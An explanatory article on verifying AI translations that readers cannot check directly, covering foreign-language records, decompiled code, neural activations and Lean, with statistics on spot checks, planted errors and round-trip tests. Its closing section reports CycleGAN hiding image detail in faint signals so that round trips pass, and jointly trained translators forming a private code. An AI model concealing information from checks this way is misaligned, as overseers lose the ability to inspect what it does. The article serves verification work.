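# Checking AI translations of things people cannot read themselves

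## Relying on an AI to read what you cannot

People now use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to translate many things they cannot read. The oldest use is translation between human languages. Newer uses include translating programs that survive only as machine instructions, the numbers inside neural networks, and mathematics written for proof-checking software. In each case, users can read the translation but must decide whether to act on it without being able to compare it with the original.

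A woman seeking asylum in the US after fleeing her abusive father referred to him in Spanish as "mi jefe", which literally means "my boss" but is also a common colloquial way to say "my father". A translation app produced "my boss", and the authorities denied her application, according to Futurism's *Language Barrier*, which retells an account that Ariel Koren gave to the Guardian. Koren founded Respond Crisis Translation, a network of emergency interpreters, which also describes the case in *The Guardian on Respond's language rights interventions*. The English was grammatical, and a person could plausibly flee an abusive employer, so an official who knew no Spanish had no reason to doubt the translation.

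In this case, the Spanish statement was the source, the thing being translated, which the person relying on the result cannot read. The app was the translator, the AI system that turns the source into something they can read.

### Four kinds of source

Programmers write software in languages such as C, with names and comments that other people can follow. A compiler turns that text into a compiled binary, a long series of numbers that encode instructions for a processor. Someone who buys a program, or finds malware on a server, usually has only the binary. Specialists can list its instructions in a notation called assembly language, but each instruction is a very small step (copy this value, compare it with that one, jump to another line), and most of the names and all of the comments are gone. *Decaf* (2026), a paper on AI systems that reverse this process, defines decompilation as translating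 such low-level code back into a form that resembles the original. Programmers call the text they write "source code", but in decompilation the source being translated is the binary. The translator cannot recover the programmer's exact text because, as *CoDe-R* (2026) points out, compilers often turn different programs into identical assembly. A correct translation is therefore any readable program that behaves the same as the binary on every input.

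A large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, processes text by passing long lists of numbers through a series of layers. The list at one layer, for one word or piece of a word, is called an activation vector. It holds information that the model has computed about the text so far, some of which never appears in the model's answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes these vectors as rich in information but opaque to a human reader, and presents one tool for translating them into English, the natural language autoencoder. No expert can read a vector directly and correct the English. A correct translation accurately describes what the vector encodes, but people can directly check only part of that description. If it says that the text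 mentions a certain person, anyone can check the text. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they have no ground truth for whether the model believes someone is testing it, because they cannot observe the belief.

Formal mathematics is mathematics that a computer can check. Lean, a widely used system for it, combines a language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs with a program that verifies them. Its trusted core, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. Most mathematics is still written in ordinary prose and symbols, and someone trained on those can easily misread Lean. For example, Lean's natural numbers start at 0 and subtraction never goes below it, as *Formal Conjectures* (2026) notes in a list of common mistakes, so 3 − 5 equals 0. An AI system may explain a Lean theorem in English, or it may translate a mathematician's English statement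 into Lean and then prove it. In both cases, the person cannot read the Lean text. A correct translation has the same hypotheses about the same objects, and its conclusion is neither stronger nor weaker. The kernel does not check this. As *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) puts it, "Lean certifies the theorem the model wrote", which may differ from the theorem the user meant.

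Many people can read foreign-language records such as affidavits, medical notes, intercepted calls and encyclopedia articles, but the person who has to make the decision cannot, and may have nobody at hand who can. A correct translation describes the same people doing the same things, with the same numbers and the same degree of certainty. Changing even a very small word can make a translation wrong. Techdirt's *How Refugee Applications Are Being Lost In (Machine) Translation* describes a Pashto-speaking refugee who told US interviewers that she had been alone during an event. An automated tool changed "I" to "we" in her written statement. The judge saw a discrepancy between the two accounts and rejected her claim. A crisis translator who reviewed the documents found the cause.

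The person relying on a record may not know that an AI system translated it. Lee (2026), in *AA v SOSHD*, describes a UK asylum appeal in which the judge noticed that a witness's letter ended with an offer to adapt the text to a formal affidavit format. When questioned, the witness said that he had written the letter in Arabic, had ChatGPT translate it, and asked his daughter to compare the two versions. The judge learned this only because the witness had left the chatbot's offer in the letter. Nobody argued that the translation was wrong.

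### Faithful and fluent

A translation is faithful if it has the same meaning as the source, with nothing false added and nothing that matters left out. It is fluent if it reads well in the target language, whether or not it is faithful. The Logic's *Ottawa rushes to build its own AI translator* describes a bilingual sign, apparently at a security checkpoint, on which the English instruction is to put keys, coins and phones "in a bin" and the French instruction is to put them in the garbage. A French speaker who checked only the French would find a correct sentence, but comparing it with the English reveals the error.

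*Decaf* shows that the more readable translation of code can be the less correct one. It compares the output of two decompilers on the same compiled function, which factorises a number. LLM4Decompile, a language model built for this task, produced a version that was easy to understand but lacked a critical condition for breaking out of a loop. Ghidra, a conventional tool that works by fixed rules, produced a version that was functionally correct but awkward to read. Someone comparing the two by eye would probably have chosen LLM4Decompile's faulty version.

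The missing loop condition is an omission, meaning that the translation leaves out something that matters in the source. An addition is content in the translation that the source does not support. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* reports that Wikipedia editors examined articles that paid contributors had translated with language models and found unsourced sentences, swapped sources and, in an article on a French Senate election of 1879, paragraphs sourced from unrelated material. Fluent, plausible additions of this kind are confabulations, and they often fit the subject well. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that, given text about a historical dynasty, their translator might name a king of that dynasty whom the text never mentions.

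Many errors both add and omit something. The translation "my boss" removes the father from the woman's statement and adds an employer. Additions and omissions also tend to occur together in a large translation. *500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) reports that AI agents rebuilding a video game from its binary produced very readable code, but invented some logic and removed other logic.

Additions are easier to check than omissions because they are visible in the translation. A reader can ask whether the king really appears in the text, or look up the cited page, as a Wikipedia editor did for an article on the La Bourdonnaye family, only to find that the page did not discuss the family at all. An omission leaves no sentence to question, so to find one, somebody has to start from the source or from independent knowledge of what it should contain.

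### Why good writing is weak evidence

There is some reason to judge human translators by the quality of their prose, because someone who writes clear, idiomatic English has often understood the original too, and confusion tends to show. Machine translation errors used to show in the prose as well. The Professional Interpreter's *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (2026) describes a 2018 traffic stop in Pennsylvania at which Google Translate turned a driver's Spanish into obviously faulty English that included "see a bear for the girl the suitcase with the coat".

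Language models have largely removed this signal. Developers train them to continue human writing, and then to give answers that people rate highly. Both kinds of training favour text that reads well, so the prose is about as smooth when the model gets the source wrong as when it gets it right. The separation between readability and accuracy is explicit in natural language autoencoders. Their training objective does not reward faithful explanations, and their readable style comes largely from an earlier stage, in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the translator on summaries written by another language model.

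A second reason is that a binary no longer contains most of the names its programmer chose, so a decompiler that prints helpful names has to infer them. Language models often infer useful names, but they can also fill gaps with something false. *SoK* (2026), a review of how well language models recover source code, warns that their output can be free of syntax errors and still slightly change what the program does. *Binary Decompilation LLM with Feedback-Driven Multi-Turn Refinement* (2026) describes a model whose first attempt at one function was readable and compiled without errors, but contained one arithmetic expression, (i + 1) * 2 + size, that gave the wrong values. The model corrected the expression only after it received the code's test results.

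Conventional decompilers tend to leave visible marks where they cannot tell what the original was. *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (2026) describes the move to language models as a shift from visible unknowns to "confident inventions". The paper examined decompiled functions from GitHub projects, counting only those that compiled successfully. Of the functions whose output contained an invented data field, type or function call, 53% behaved differently from the original, compared with 20% of those without one. Inventions are thus a strong warning sign, but a person who has only the translation cannot easily spot them, and their absence does not guarantee that the translation is correct.

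Compiling shows that code or Lean is well formed, which is roughly what fluency shows about prose. Zhang and colleagues had an AI agent translate 227 university-level statements into Lean, and the agent could test its output on the compiler and revise it. The output compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but only 57.7% passed a stricter test of meaning, and human reviewers confirmed that most of the difference was due to mistranslation.

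### Four checks

If the look of a translation cannot settle the matter, the person relying on it needs some other test. Four are in common use:

- A spot check has someone or something that can read the source compare a sample of passages with it.
- A round-trip test translates the translation back and compares the result with the source.
- A comparison of independent translators gives the same source to two or more translators, which work separately, and looks for differences between their results.
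- A consistency probe tests whether several outputs of a translator fit each other, or fit known facts, without anyone reading the source.

Each of these checks can pass a wrong translation. A round trip catches some errors. At a traffic stop in Kansas in 2017, a trooper used Google Translate to ask a driver, "Can I search the car?" It produced "¿Puedo buscar el auto?", and The Professional Interpreter recounts that putting this back through the system gave "Can I find the car?", which exposed the error. A round trip would probably have missed the error in the asylum seeker's statement, because the ordinary Spanish for "my boss" is "mi jefe" and translating it back would have reproduced her words exactly.

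### What a pass is worth

For all four checks, a pass is evidence that a translation is faithful only to the extent that a wrong translation would have failed. The most important number is therefore the share of wrong translations that pass, and a lower share makes a pass stronger evidence.

Suppose a translation has an 80% chance of being right before it is checked, and right translations pass the check 95% of the time. Out of 1,000 translations, 800 are right, and 760 of those pass. If the 200 wrong translations pass 60% of the time, 120 of them pass too. Then 760 of the 880 passes are right, so a pass raises confidence from 80% to about 86%. If wrong translations pass only 5% of the time, 10 of them pass. Then 760 of the 770 passes are right, so a pass raises confidence to about 99%.

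In general, let p be the chance that the translation is right before the check, r the pass rate of right translations and w the pass rate of wrong ones. The chance that a translation is right, given that it has passed, is

pr / (pr + (1 − p)w).

With p at 80% and r at 95%, the result depends on w as follows:

| Pass rate of wrong translations | Wrong translations that pass, out of 200 | Confidence after a pass |
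|---|---|---|
| 95% | 190 | 80% |
| 60% | 120 | 86% |
| 30% | 60 | 93% |
| 5% | 10 | 99% |
| 1% | 2 | 99.7% |

In the top row, wrong translations pass as often as right ones, so the check adds nothing, however much work went into it. Judging by fluency adds almost nothing. If 99% of right translations and 97% of wrong ones read well, then seeing that a translation reads well raises confidence that it is right from 80% to only 80.3%.

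The result also depends on the starting figure. If that is 50%, a pass on the lenient check (60%) raises it to only 61%, while a pass on the strict one (5%) raises it to 95%. A sensible starting figure depends on the translator and the source. Zhang and colleagues also tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on their 227 statements. The automatic test rejected 54 of the two models' outputs, but a closer review attributed only 4 of those rejections to translation errors, which suggests a starting figure well above 80% for similar material. For human languages with little training data, the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, warns that translations may be incoherent and that even fluent ones can contain errors a non-speaker cannot detect.

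The same arithmetic applies to failures. The lenient check fails 40 right translations and 80 wrong ones, so one failure in three is a false alarm. The strict check fails 40 right translations and 190 wrong ones, so about one failure in six is a false alarm.

Passing a second check raises confidence in a translation only if the two checks miss different errors. If two lenient checks err independently, 36% of wrong translations would pass both, and confidence in a translation that passed both would rise to about 91%. If both checks miss the same errors, the second adds almost nothing.

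The rate also has to describe the check as people actually carry it out. Mednick, Burke and Biesecker (2025), in *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*, report that the Israeli military requires someone who knows Arabic to check machine translations of intercepted messages. An intelligence officer nevertheless told them of targeting mistakes that relied on wrong translations from Arabic to Hebrew. Perhaps nobody checked those translations, or the checker missed the errors. Both belong in the pass rate, because either one leaves people relying on a wrong translation.

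Organisations seldom publish how often their AI checkers pass flawed translations. After the Wikipedia editors' complaints, the Open Knowledge Association, the non-profit that paid the translators, began requiring a second language model to compare each finished draft with the original. Its founder, Jonathan Zimmermann, told 404 Media that early findings suggested the step was "highly effective at detecting potential issues", but acknowledged that AI checks on AI can fail at very high rates and that this one only supplements human review. To measure how often the second model passes flawed drafts, the association would need to test it on drafts already known to contain errors, because counting the problems it finds does not show how many it misses.

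## Having a sample checked by someone who can read the source

A spot check is the most direct of the four checks. If the source is long, the checker will usually have time to compare only part of it with the translation. Suppose an investigator has an AI translation of a 10,000-page archive and can afford to have a bilingual checker read 60 pages. How much the investigator can learn about the other 9,940 pages depends on how they choose the 60 and how many of the errors in those pages the checker notices.

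### Drawing and checking the sample

The investigator first chooses a unit, such as a page, a paragraph or, for a program, a function. The same budget covers more units if they are smaller, but the checker must still see the surrounding text, because the meaning of a pronoun or an abbreviation may depend on an earlier page. The list of units to sample from should come from the source, because a list made from the translation would leave out any page the translator skipped.

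Every page should have the same chance of selection, so the investigator numbers the pages and uses a random number generator to pick 60. Taking the first 60 pages would be less reliable, because routine letters may come first and difficult handwriting later. The investigator should draw the sample after the translator has finished, so that nobody can take special care over those pages.

The checker should then receive the source and the translation without the translator's explanations or confidence ratings, because existing notes can sway even professionals. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) gave professional translators machine translations with errors already marked. To some of these they had added false marks, which labelled words as major errors even though three earlier checkers had found nothing wrong with them. The professionals left 13% of the false marks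 unchanged in Chinese–English translations and 25% in English–German ones, and one person left 79%. The experiment did not cover notes that defend a passage, as a translator's notes usually do, but the result is reason enough to withhold them.

The checker records the severity of each error. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) sets out a widely used scheme based on Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework in which trained professionals mark and classify every error. A major error is a real error of translation or grammar, a minor error is a smaller imperfection, and a neutral mark records a purely subjective objection. Major errors count 5 points, most minor ones 1, and minor punctuation errors 0.1. The scheme has no "critical" level, because whether an error is critical often depends on the context.

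Before the checking starts, the investigator, who knows the context, should write down which errors would change the decision, such as a wrong name, date or sum, or a missing "not". A page with at least one such error counts as bad. Large evaluations often record less about each error. *In the Blind* (2026) describes the 2026 human evaluation for the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), an annual competition. In that evaluation, 383 people marked 561,481 errors and graded each as minor or major, but the type of error was not recorded. For a single archive, the type is worth recording because a term mistranslated once may be wrong on many other pages.

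### How many bad pages a clean sample leaves possible

Suppose the checker finds no bad page among the 60. Let p be the share of bad pages in the whole archive. One random page is good with probability 1 − p, and n random pages are all good with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, as long as the sample is a small part of the archive. The larger p is, the less likely a clean sample becomes. By the usual convention, the 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time:

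(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np is about 3 and

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Medical researchers use it for side effects that no patient in a trial has had. It works well for samples of more than about 30. For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, and for 90% it becomes 2.3. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends choosing the confidence level to suit the study instead of always using 95%.

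If all 60 sampled pages are good, the upper bound on the share of bad pages is 3/60, or 5%, so about 500 of the 10,000 pages could still be bad, though there may be none. A clean sample is weak evidence against less common errors. If 100 pages are bad, 60 random pages will all be good 55% of the time, compared with about 5% of the time if 500 are bad.

A spot check is almost useless for finding a single bad page. If someone has altered one page, or the translator has reversed the meaning of one order, a sample of 60 pages from 10,000 has a 0.6% chance of including it. To have a 95% chance, the checker would need to read 9,500 pages.

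| Random pages checked, all good | Upper bound on bad pages | Bad pages still possible in 10,000 | Chance of including one particular page |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 60 | 5% | 500 | 0.6% |
| 300 | 1% | 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 | 10% |

If the checker finds one bad page, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and with two, about 6.3. One bad page in 60 therefore gives a bound of about 8%. Correcting that page and then reporting a clean sample would be a mistake, because the sample is used to estimate how many of the unread pages are bad, and correcting one page in it doesn't fix any of those.

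### When to depart from simple random sampling

A simple random sample can miss a small but important group of pages. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 pages are medical reports. A sample of 60 pages will contain about one medical report on average, and 30% of the time it will contain none. Dividing the archive into groups, which statisticians call strata, and sampling each one separately solves this problem. The rule of three then applies within each group, so a 5% bound on the error rate for medical reports takes a sample of about 60 of them.

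The checker should read every passage that the decision depends on. In the asylum cases described earlier, the outcome depended on a word for "father" and on the difference between "I" and "we", and no sample of other sentences would have exposed either error. The investigator must leave these hand-picked passages out of the calculation for the rest of the archive, because the rule of three applies only to pages drawn at random. For the same reason, the rule does not apply to the fixed test suites that programmers run on decompiled code, which are another kind of spot check.

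Errors also cluster. A translator that misreads a name will probably misread it throughout a document, and one bad scan can spoil a whole file. The bound still holds if the investigator draws 60 pages separately from across the archive, but not if the investigator draws six documents of ten pages each to save the checker time. In the worst case, the pages of each document are either all good or all bad, so 60 clean pages count as only six observations. The shortcut 3/n is too rough for such a small sample, but solving the original equation with n = 6 gives a bound of 39%. Clustering helps once the checker finds an error, because the investigator can search the translation for the same name or term.

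### Measuring the checker with planted errors

So far the arithmetic has assumed that the checker notices every bad page. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises anyone who reads that a trial found no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. The same question applies here. If the checker catches only a share d of the bad pages, a random page fails the check with probability dp, and the bound becomes

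p ≈ 3/(dn).

If a checker who catches 70% of bad pages finds none in a sample of 60, the upper bound on the share of bad pages rises from 5% to about 7%, or about 700 pages.

The investigator can estimate d by planting errors. Someone who reads both languages takes copies of translated pages that appear to be right, puts one known error in each, and mixes them into the checker's pile. The share of planted errors that the checker reports is the estimate of d. The planted errors should resemble the ones that would matter. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, planted 13 errors in texts given to professional translators by negating statements, reversing adjectives, changing numbers and corrupting acronyms. Some planted errors should also be deleted sentences, because omissions are hard to see.

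Some planted errors turn out to be absurd, or not to be errors at all. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a study of discrepancies between language versions of farm machinery manuals, generated its planted errors by rule and then had a person test a selection of them for validity. In a separate check of 120 questions, 3 were dropped because the altered English made no sense. The sheet for the validity test left out whether the study had already accepted or rejected each change, so the person judging it could not be influenced by the earlier decision. An investigator should likewise not tell the checker which pages contain a planted error, since a checker who knows will look harder at those pages.

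Measuring a checker well takes a fair number of planted errors. By the rule of three, a checker who catches all 30 planted errors may still miss up to 10% of errors. If a checker catches 21 of 30, the measured rate is 70%, but the true rate could be as low as about 53%, which would put the bound for 60 clean pages at about 9%.

The pile should also include pages known to be right, because a checker who marks everything will catch every planted error. *Real-World Summarization* (2025), which tested summaries rather than translations, gave 124 crowd workers (people hired online for small tasks) two examples each as attention checks, with a bonus for passing both. Only 24% passed, and marking too much was a common fault.

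### How many errors human checkers miss

Professional translators miss a substantial share of planted errors. Van Tellingen, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Smarter edits?*, asked eight of them, most with more than ten years' experience, to correct machine translations from English into Dutch. Each 200-word text contained two planted critical errors, such as a changed negation, a serious mistranslation or a serious omission. Working without help, the translators fixed 62.5% of the errors. That figure is based on only 32 chances to fix an error, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 80%. Correcting a text also differs somewhat from checking one.

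Some checkers leave nonsense unmarked. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Error Span Annotation*, replaced parts of German translations with random words. An English equivalent would be "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense". Professionals trained in MQM marked 76% of these passages, and bilingual annotators using a simpler method marked 56%. The bilingual annotators still scored the damaged version below the original in 86% of cases, so some probably noticed the damage but did not mark it. Subtle errors are probably harder to catch than random words.

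These rates would have the following effect on the bound from 60 clean pages:

| Share of bad pages that the checker catches | Where the figure comes from | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | The plain rule of three | 5.0% |
| 76% | Trained professionals, random words | 6.6% |
| 62.5% | Professional translators, critical errors | 8.0% |
| 56% | Bilingual annotators, random words | 8.9% |

Checkers are also inconsistent about where the errors are. When Kocmi and colleagues had MQM professionals repeat their work two months later, the second round overlapped with the first on only about 29% of errors. The professionals were more consistent, at about 82%, about whether a passage contained any major error, which is the more relevant figure for a spot check that only sorts pages into good and bad.

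Two checkers can disagree because one has missed an error or because they have different standards. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, measured agreement with F1, a score that is 1 when two people mark all the same errors and 0 when they have none in common. Even when an overlap of a single character counted as a match, human checkers scored at most 0.51. For omissions they scored 0.36. Agreement was especially low for Maasai, a language with little digital text, so checkers may be least dependable in the languages where AI translation is also least dependable.

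A second reading helps, and much of the benefit comes from catching errors the first one missed. In the study by Riley and colleagues, professionals who reviewed their own work marked 30% more errors in one language pair and 41% more in the other. Those who reviewed a colleague's work marked 55% to 59% more. If two checkers each catch 70% of bad pages and their misses are independent, together they catch 91%, and the bound for 60 clean pages falls from 7.1% to 5.5%. In practice, both will tend to miss the same hard cases, so the gain will be smaller.

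### Experts, amateurs and fluent drafts

A person can know both languages and still be a poor checker. Freitag and colleagues had crowd workers and professional translators rate the same English–German translations from 0 to 6. The crowd workers gave the best human translation 5.31 and the weakest machine translation 4.85, while the professionals gave them 5.16 and 3.32. The crowd workers saw little difference between a good translation and a much worse one, and a spot check depends on seeing that difference. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) cites earlier work with the same result across 11 languages, in which crowd workers scored machine output higher than professionals did and corrected very little of it.

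Several studies suggest that a fluent draft makes reviewers overlook errors, but none is conclusive. *StalePO* (2026) examined 24,220 passages that an older system had translated from English into Hindi and people had then corrected. The corrected text was closer to the old draft than to a newer model's translation in 55% of cases, and closer to the newer translation in 24%. Editors evidently stay close to the draft, but that is partly their job, and it doesn't show that they miss errors.

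In *Meaning-Making Process and Error Dynamics in ChatGPT-Mediated Translation* (Mihalache and Varela Salinas, 2026), 20 students corrected ChatGPT's Spanish version of a German news item about inflation. They tended to trust fluent sentences whose meaning was slightly off, and they introduced errors into sentences that had been right. But their German was only at about intermediate level, and the study had no clumsy draft for comparison, so it can't show how much the fluency mattered. An investigator can measure a checker's catch rate without waiting for better studies, by planting errors in the translator's own fluent output. That rate already includes any effect of the fluency.

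Unlike the translator's own notes, automatic error marks direct the checker towards possible errors. Sarti and colleagues found that professionals fixed 16–20% more of the planted errors when software highlighted suspect words. In the Dutch study, the share fixed rose from 62.5% to between 84% and 91%. That overstates what the software can do, because it found only 10 or 11 of the 16 planted errors and van Tellingen and colleagues added the missing highlights by hand.

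Checkers may look only at the highlighted words. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, tested this by leaving planted nonsense unmarked while an AI system marked other suspected errors. Checkers with the AI marks still caught 71% of the planted passages, compared with 56% for checkers without them. But the marks seemed to do harm on another measure, as the share of cases in which checkers scored the damaged version below the original fell from 86% to 76%. Marks from a separate system still seem worth having if the checker reads the whole page and the investigator measures the catch rate with the marks in place.

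An AI system can also replace the human checker, but it may have blind spots. Almaghout and colleagues tested four language models as checkers of translations from English into Egyptian Arabic. About 60% of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic instead, and the instructions were to score those zero. The human checkers did so consistently, but the models gave them high scores. All four models are older than the best current ones, but AI checkers still need to be tested with planted errors as much as human checkers do, including human reviewers required by law.

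### When nobody can read the sample

Sometimes the investigator cannot find anyone to read even 60 pages. The language may have few speakers who are willing to help, and nobody can read a neural network's activations. The investigator can instead test the translator on sources of the same kind whose correct translation is already known. A programmer can compile a program, give the binary to the decompiler and compare the result with the original code. For a foreign language, the test can use documents that already have a careful human translation. If the translator translates 60 such sources without a serious error, the rule of three again gives a bound of 5%, but only for sources like those in the test.

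The real source may differ from samples with known answers in several ways. One is that the translator may have already seen the samples' answers. Language models learn from public text, which can include test sets and their solutions. Almaghout and colleagues raise this concern about one of their own data sets, which dates from 2023 and may have been in the training data of the models they tested, while their privately held set could not have been. A good result on famous programs or published translations may therefore be partly due to memory.

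Sources with known answers also tend to be easier to translate. Somebody could already read them, so they are more likely to be in a standard dialect, in clear type and on common subjects. An archive that nobody can read may have none of these features. Similarly, a decompiler may do well on small programs compiled with ordinary settings and badly on malware whose author tried to make it unreadable.

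The known answers may be unreliable, since many reference translations began as machine drafts that people corrected. *StalePO* found that scoring against these references can reverse the ranking of systems, because better translations moved further from the old draft's wording and so received worse scores. A checker who compares meanings will avoid this problem, which affects programs that count matching words.

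A known-answer test works best with new material that closely matches the real source. For a binary, the investigator can commission a program that has never been public and compile it with the same compiler and settings. For an archive, a speaker of the right dialect can write pages in the same style and translate them, even if confidentiality, for example, prevents them from seeing the real documents. Mixing these pages into the batch means the AI translates them under the same conditions as the rest. Because the material is new, the AI cannot have memorised the answers, and the close match makes the test more similar in difficulty to the real source. The investigator still has to judge how close that match is without anyone having read the source.

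## Translating back and comparing with the original

A round-trip test does not require anyone who can read the source, because it compares the back-translation with the source itself. The return translator may be a compiler, which turns decompiled code back into a binary, or a second language model, which translates the English version of an Arabic letter back into Arabic.

The person relying on a translation usually can't compare the original with the back-translation, because they can't read either one. A program can compare two binaries byte by byte. For two Arabic letters, a program can measure how many words they share, or a model can judge whether they mean the same thing. The comparison is easier for someone who wrote the original but can't read the translation, such as a mathematician whose English statement an AI system has translated into Lean, because the original and the back-translation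 are both in English.

### What a perfect return proves

Let x be the source, T the translator and R the return translator. The translation passes if

R(T(x)) = x.

If this holds for every source in a collection, then T never gives two of those sources the same translation. If it did, R would receive the same text both times and could return only one of the two sources. Each translation therefore contains, in some form, everything needed to rebuild its source, but someone reading the translation in its plain sense may not get that information.

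To see how much room this leaves for error, take a pair T and R that passes, and let p be any relabelling of the outputs. A relabelling exchanges outputs among themselves in a way that can always be undone, and p⁻¹ is the rule that undoes it. Now build a new translator that applies T and then p, and a new return translator that applies p⁻¹ and then R. For every source,

R(p⁻¹(p(T(x)))) = R(T(x)) = x.

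The new pair passes whenever the old one did, whatever p does to the meaning.

For example, "El prestamista entregará 10.000 euros al prestatario" means "The lender shall hand over 10,000 euros to the borrower". Suppose a translator puts Spanish loan contracts into fluent, correct English, except that it always swaps the words "lender" and "borrower". It writes "The borrower shall hand over 10,000 euros to the lender". If the return translator swaps the two words back before translating into Spanish, the original sentence returns word for word. Testing more contracts doesn't help, because they all pass, even though every translation gives each party the other's rights and duties. With three parties, there are six ways to assign the roles, five of them wrong, and a round trip cannot distinguish between them.

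*Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space* (Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen, 2020) proves a version of this result for CycleGAN, an image-translation system that learns by translating images and then translating them back. Its training also requires the translated images, taken together, to look like real ones. The paper shows that rearranging the source images before translating, and undoing the rearrangement on the way back, preserves a pair of translators' perfect score, provided that the rearrangement leaves every kind of image as common as before. It also proves that any two perfect pairs differ by exactly one such rearrangement. A perfect score therefore narrows the choice to a family of translators but doesn't identify the right one. In the paper's experiments, neural networks did learn unwanted rearrangements.

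### Why the return translator must be fixed in advance

The swapped contracts pass only because the return translator changed along with the translator. If R stays as it was, it takes "borrower" in the ordinary sense and writes "prestatario" where the contract has "prestamista", and the error shows. More generally, if R is fixed, a relabelled translation passes only when

R(p(T(x))) = x,

so p can only exchange outputs that R turns into the same source. If R understands English correctly, those outputs are different wordings of the same meaning, or differ only in something that R ignores.

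The test is therefore informative when R takes the translation in its plain sense and was fixed beforehand, independently of T. In the formula for what a pass is worth, the pass rate of wrong translations is then roughly the chance that R happens to undo T's error. Even a separately developed R will sometimes do this, by coincidence or because it shares a habit with T. But training the pair on the round trip rewards R for undoing whatever T does. Wrong translations can then pass as often as right ones, in which case a pass is no evidence that the translation is right.

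This gives a rough ranking of return translators, from the most independent to the least:

| Return translator | How it might undo an error | What a pass is worth |
|---|---|---|
| A compiler | It follows fixed rules and does not guess what the author meant | The most, for everything that affects its output |
| A person who has not seen the source | May guess the intended meaning and correct the text without noticing | A good deal |
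| An unrelated model | Has probably learned some of the same habits from similar public text | Less, and it varies with the material |
| The same model, in a separate request | May repeat the same misunderstanding in reverse | Little for errors of understanding |
| A model trained jointly with T | Training favours any code that works | Almost nothing by itself |

The order follows from the argument above, and experiments support parts of it. A compiler is available only when the translation is program code. If that code recompiles to an identical binary, this is strong evidence that it behaves correctly.

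The back-translator should not have access to the original text, because a model that has seen the original tends to repeat it. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested this on English requirements paired with formal specifications, some of them deliberately wrong. One model translated each specification back into English, and a second compared the result with the requirement. When the first model could also read the requirement, the share of wrong specifications that the pair caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points.

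A return translator can also predict what the source probably says without seeing it. *INVAR-Agri* measured this effect in farm machinery manuals, using 5,332 planted errors in 24 languages and a small language model that translated the altered text back into English. Some of the errors weakened "must" to "should". Before further training, the model kept 94% of these in its English, where a reviewer could see them. After training on ten other manuals from the same manufacturer, it kept only 30% and restored the original "must" in 62% of cases. For example, an Estonian sentence altered to say that used oil "should" be collected came back with "must".

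The model's scores on standard measures of translation quality also rose, because its output was closer to the official English. Anyone choosing a return translator by those scores would have picked the worse one for this purpose. Memorised sentences explain only part of the effect. On text resembling the training manuals, the trained model hid 71–73% of the weakened obligations, but on new text it still hid 37–49%. *INVAR-Agri* suggests that the model had also learned a convention. Where the English manuals had an obligation such as "must", the other language often used another form, such as a plain imperative, so training taught the model to write "must" for those forms too. A general-purpose model could probably do the same with a well-known treaty or a standard contract.

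### Wrong translations that pass

Translating back cannot expose a false addition that the return translator ignores. If a decompiler adds the comment "saves a backup" to a routine that deletes files, the code still compiles to the same binary, because compilers skip comments. The test confirms the instructions but is no evidence about the comment, which may be the only part that a non-programmer understands.

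Comparing the back-translation with the original also misses errors that the return translator makes in reverse. Somers (2005), in *Round-Trip Translation*, gave a free online system the English idiom "tit for tat". It produced "melharuco para o tat", which is meaningless in Portuguese, and then translated that back as "tit for tat". Systems of that period often fell back on translating word by word, and reversing the substitutions restores the original however bad the translation in between.

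Translating back can even make a wrong translation look better than the correct one. In the asylum seeker's case, the incorrect "my boss" would have passed because it translates back to her original "mi jefe". The correct "my father" would have come back as "mi padre", which looks like a mismatch unless the person comparing them knows that "jefe" can colloquially mean "father".

A translator and its return translator can also develop a private code, in which the translation carries information that is not part of its plain meaning. The best-known example comes from CycleGAN, which Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017) described in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*. CycleGAN was designed to translate between two kinds of image, such as photographs and paintings, without any matched examples to learn from. The researchers trained two networks together,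 one for each direction, and penalised any difference between an image and its round-trip copy. Two further networks learned to tell generated images from real ones, which pushed the translations to look realistic. The paper compares the round-trip requirement to human translators' use of back-translation.

In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained the system on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One photograph showed a white roof with black dots. The map made from it showed the roof as solid grey, yet the photograph rebuilt from that map had the dots in the right places. When Chu and colleagues raised the map's contrast, they found faint variations in areas that had looked blank. The network had encoded the missing detail there, in a signal too weak for a person to notice.

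Nobody had designed the system to do this. Many photographs, with different roof colours or tree positions, can match the same map, so an ordinary map doesn't contain enough information to rebuild one exactly. But the system was still trained to reproduce the original photograph exactly, and hiding the detail in the map was a way to do that.

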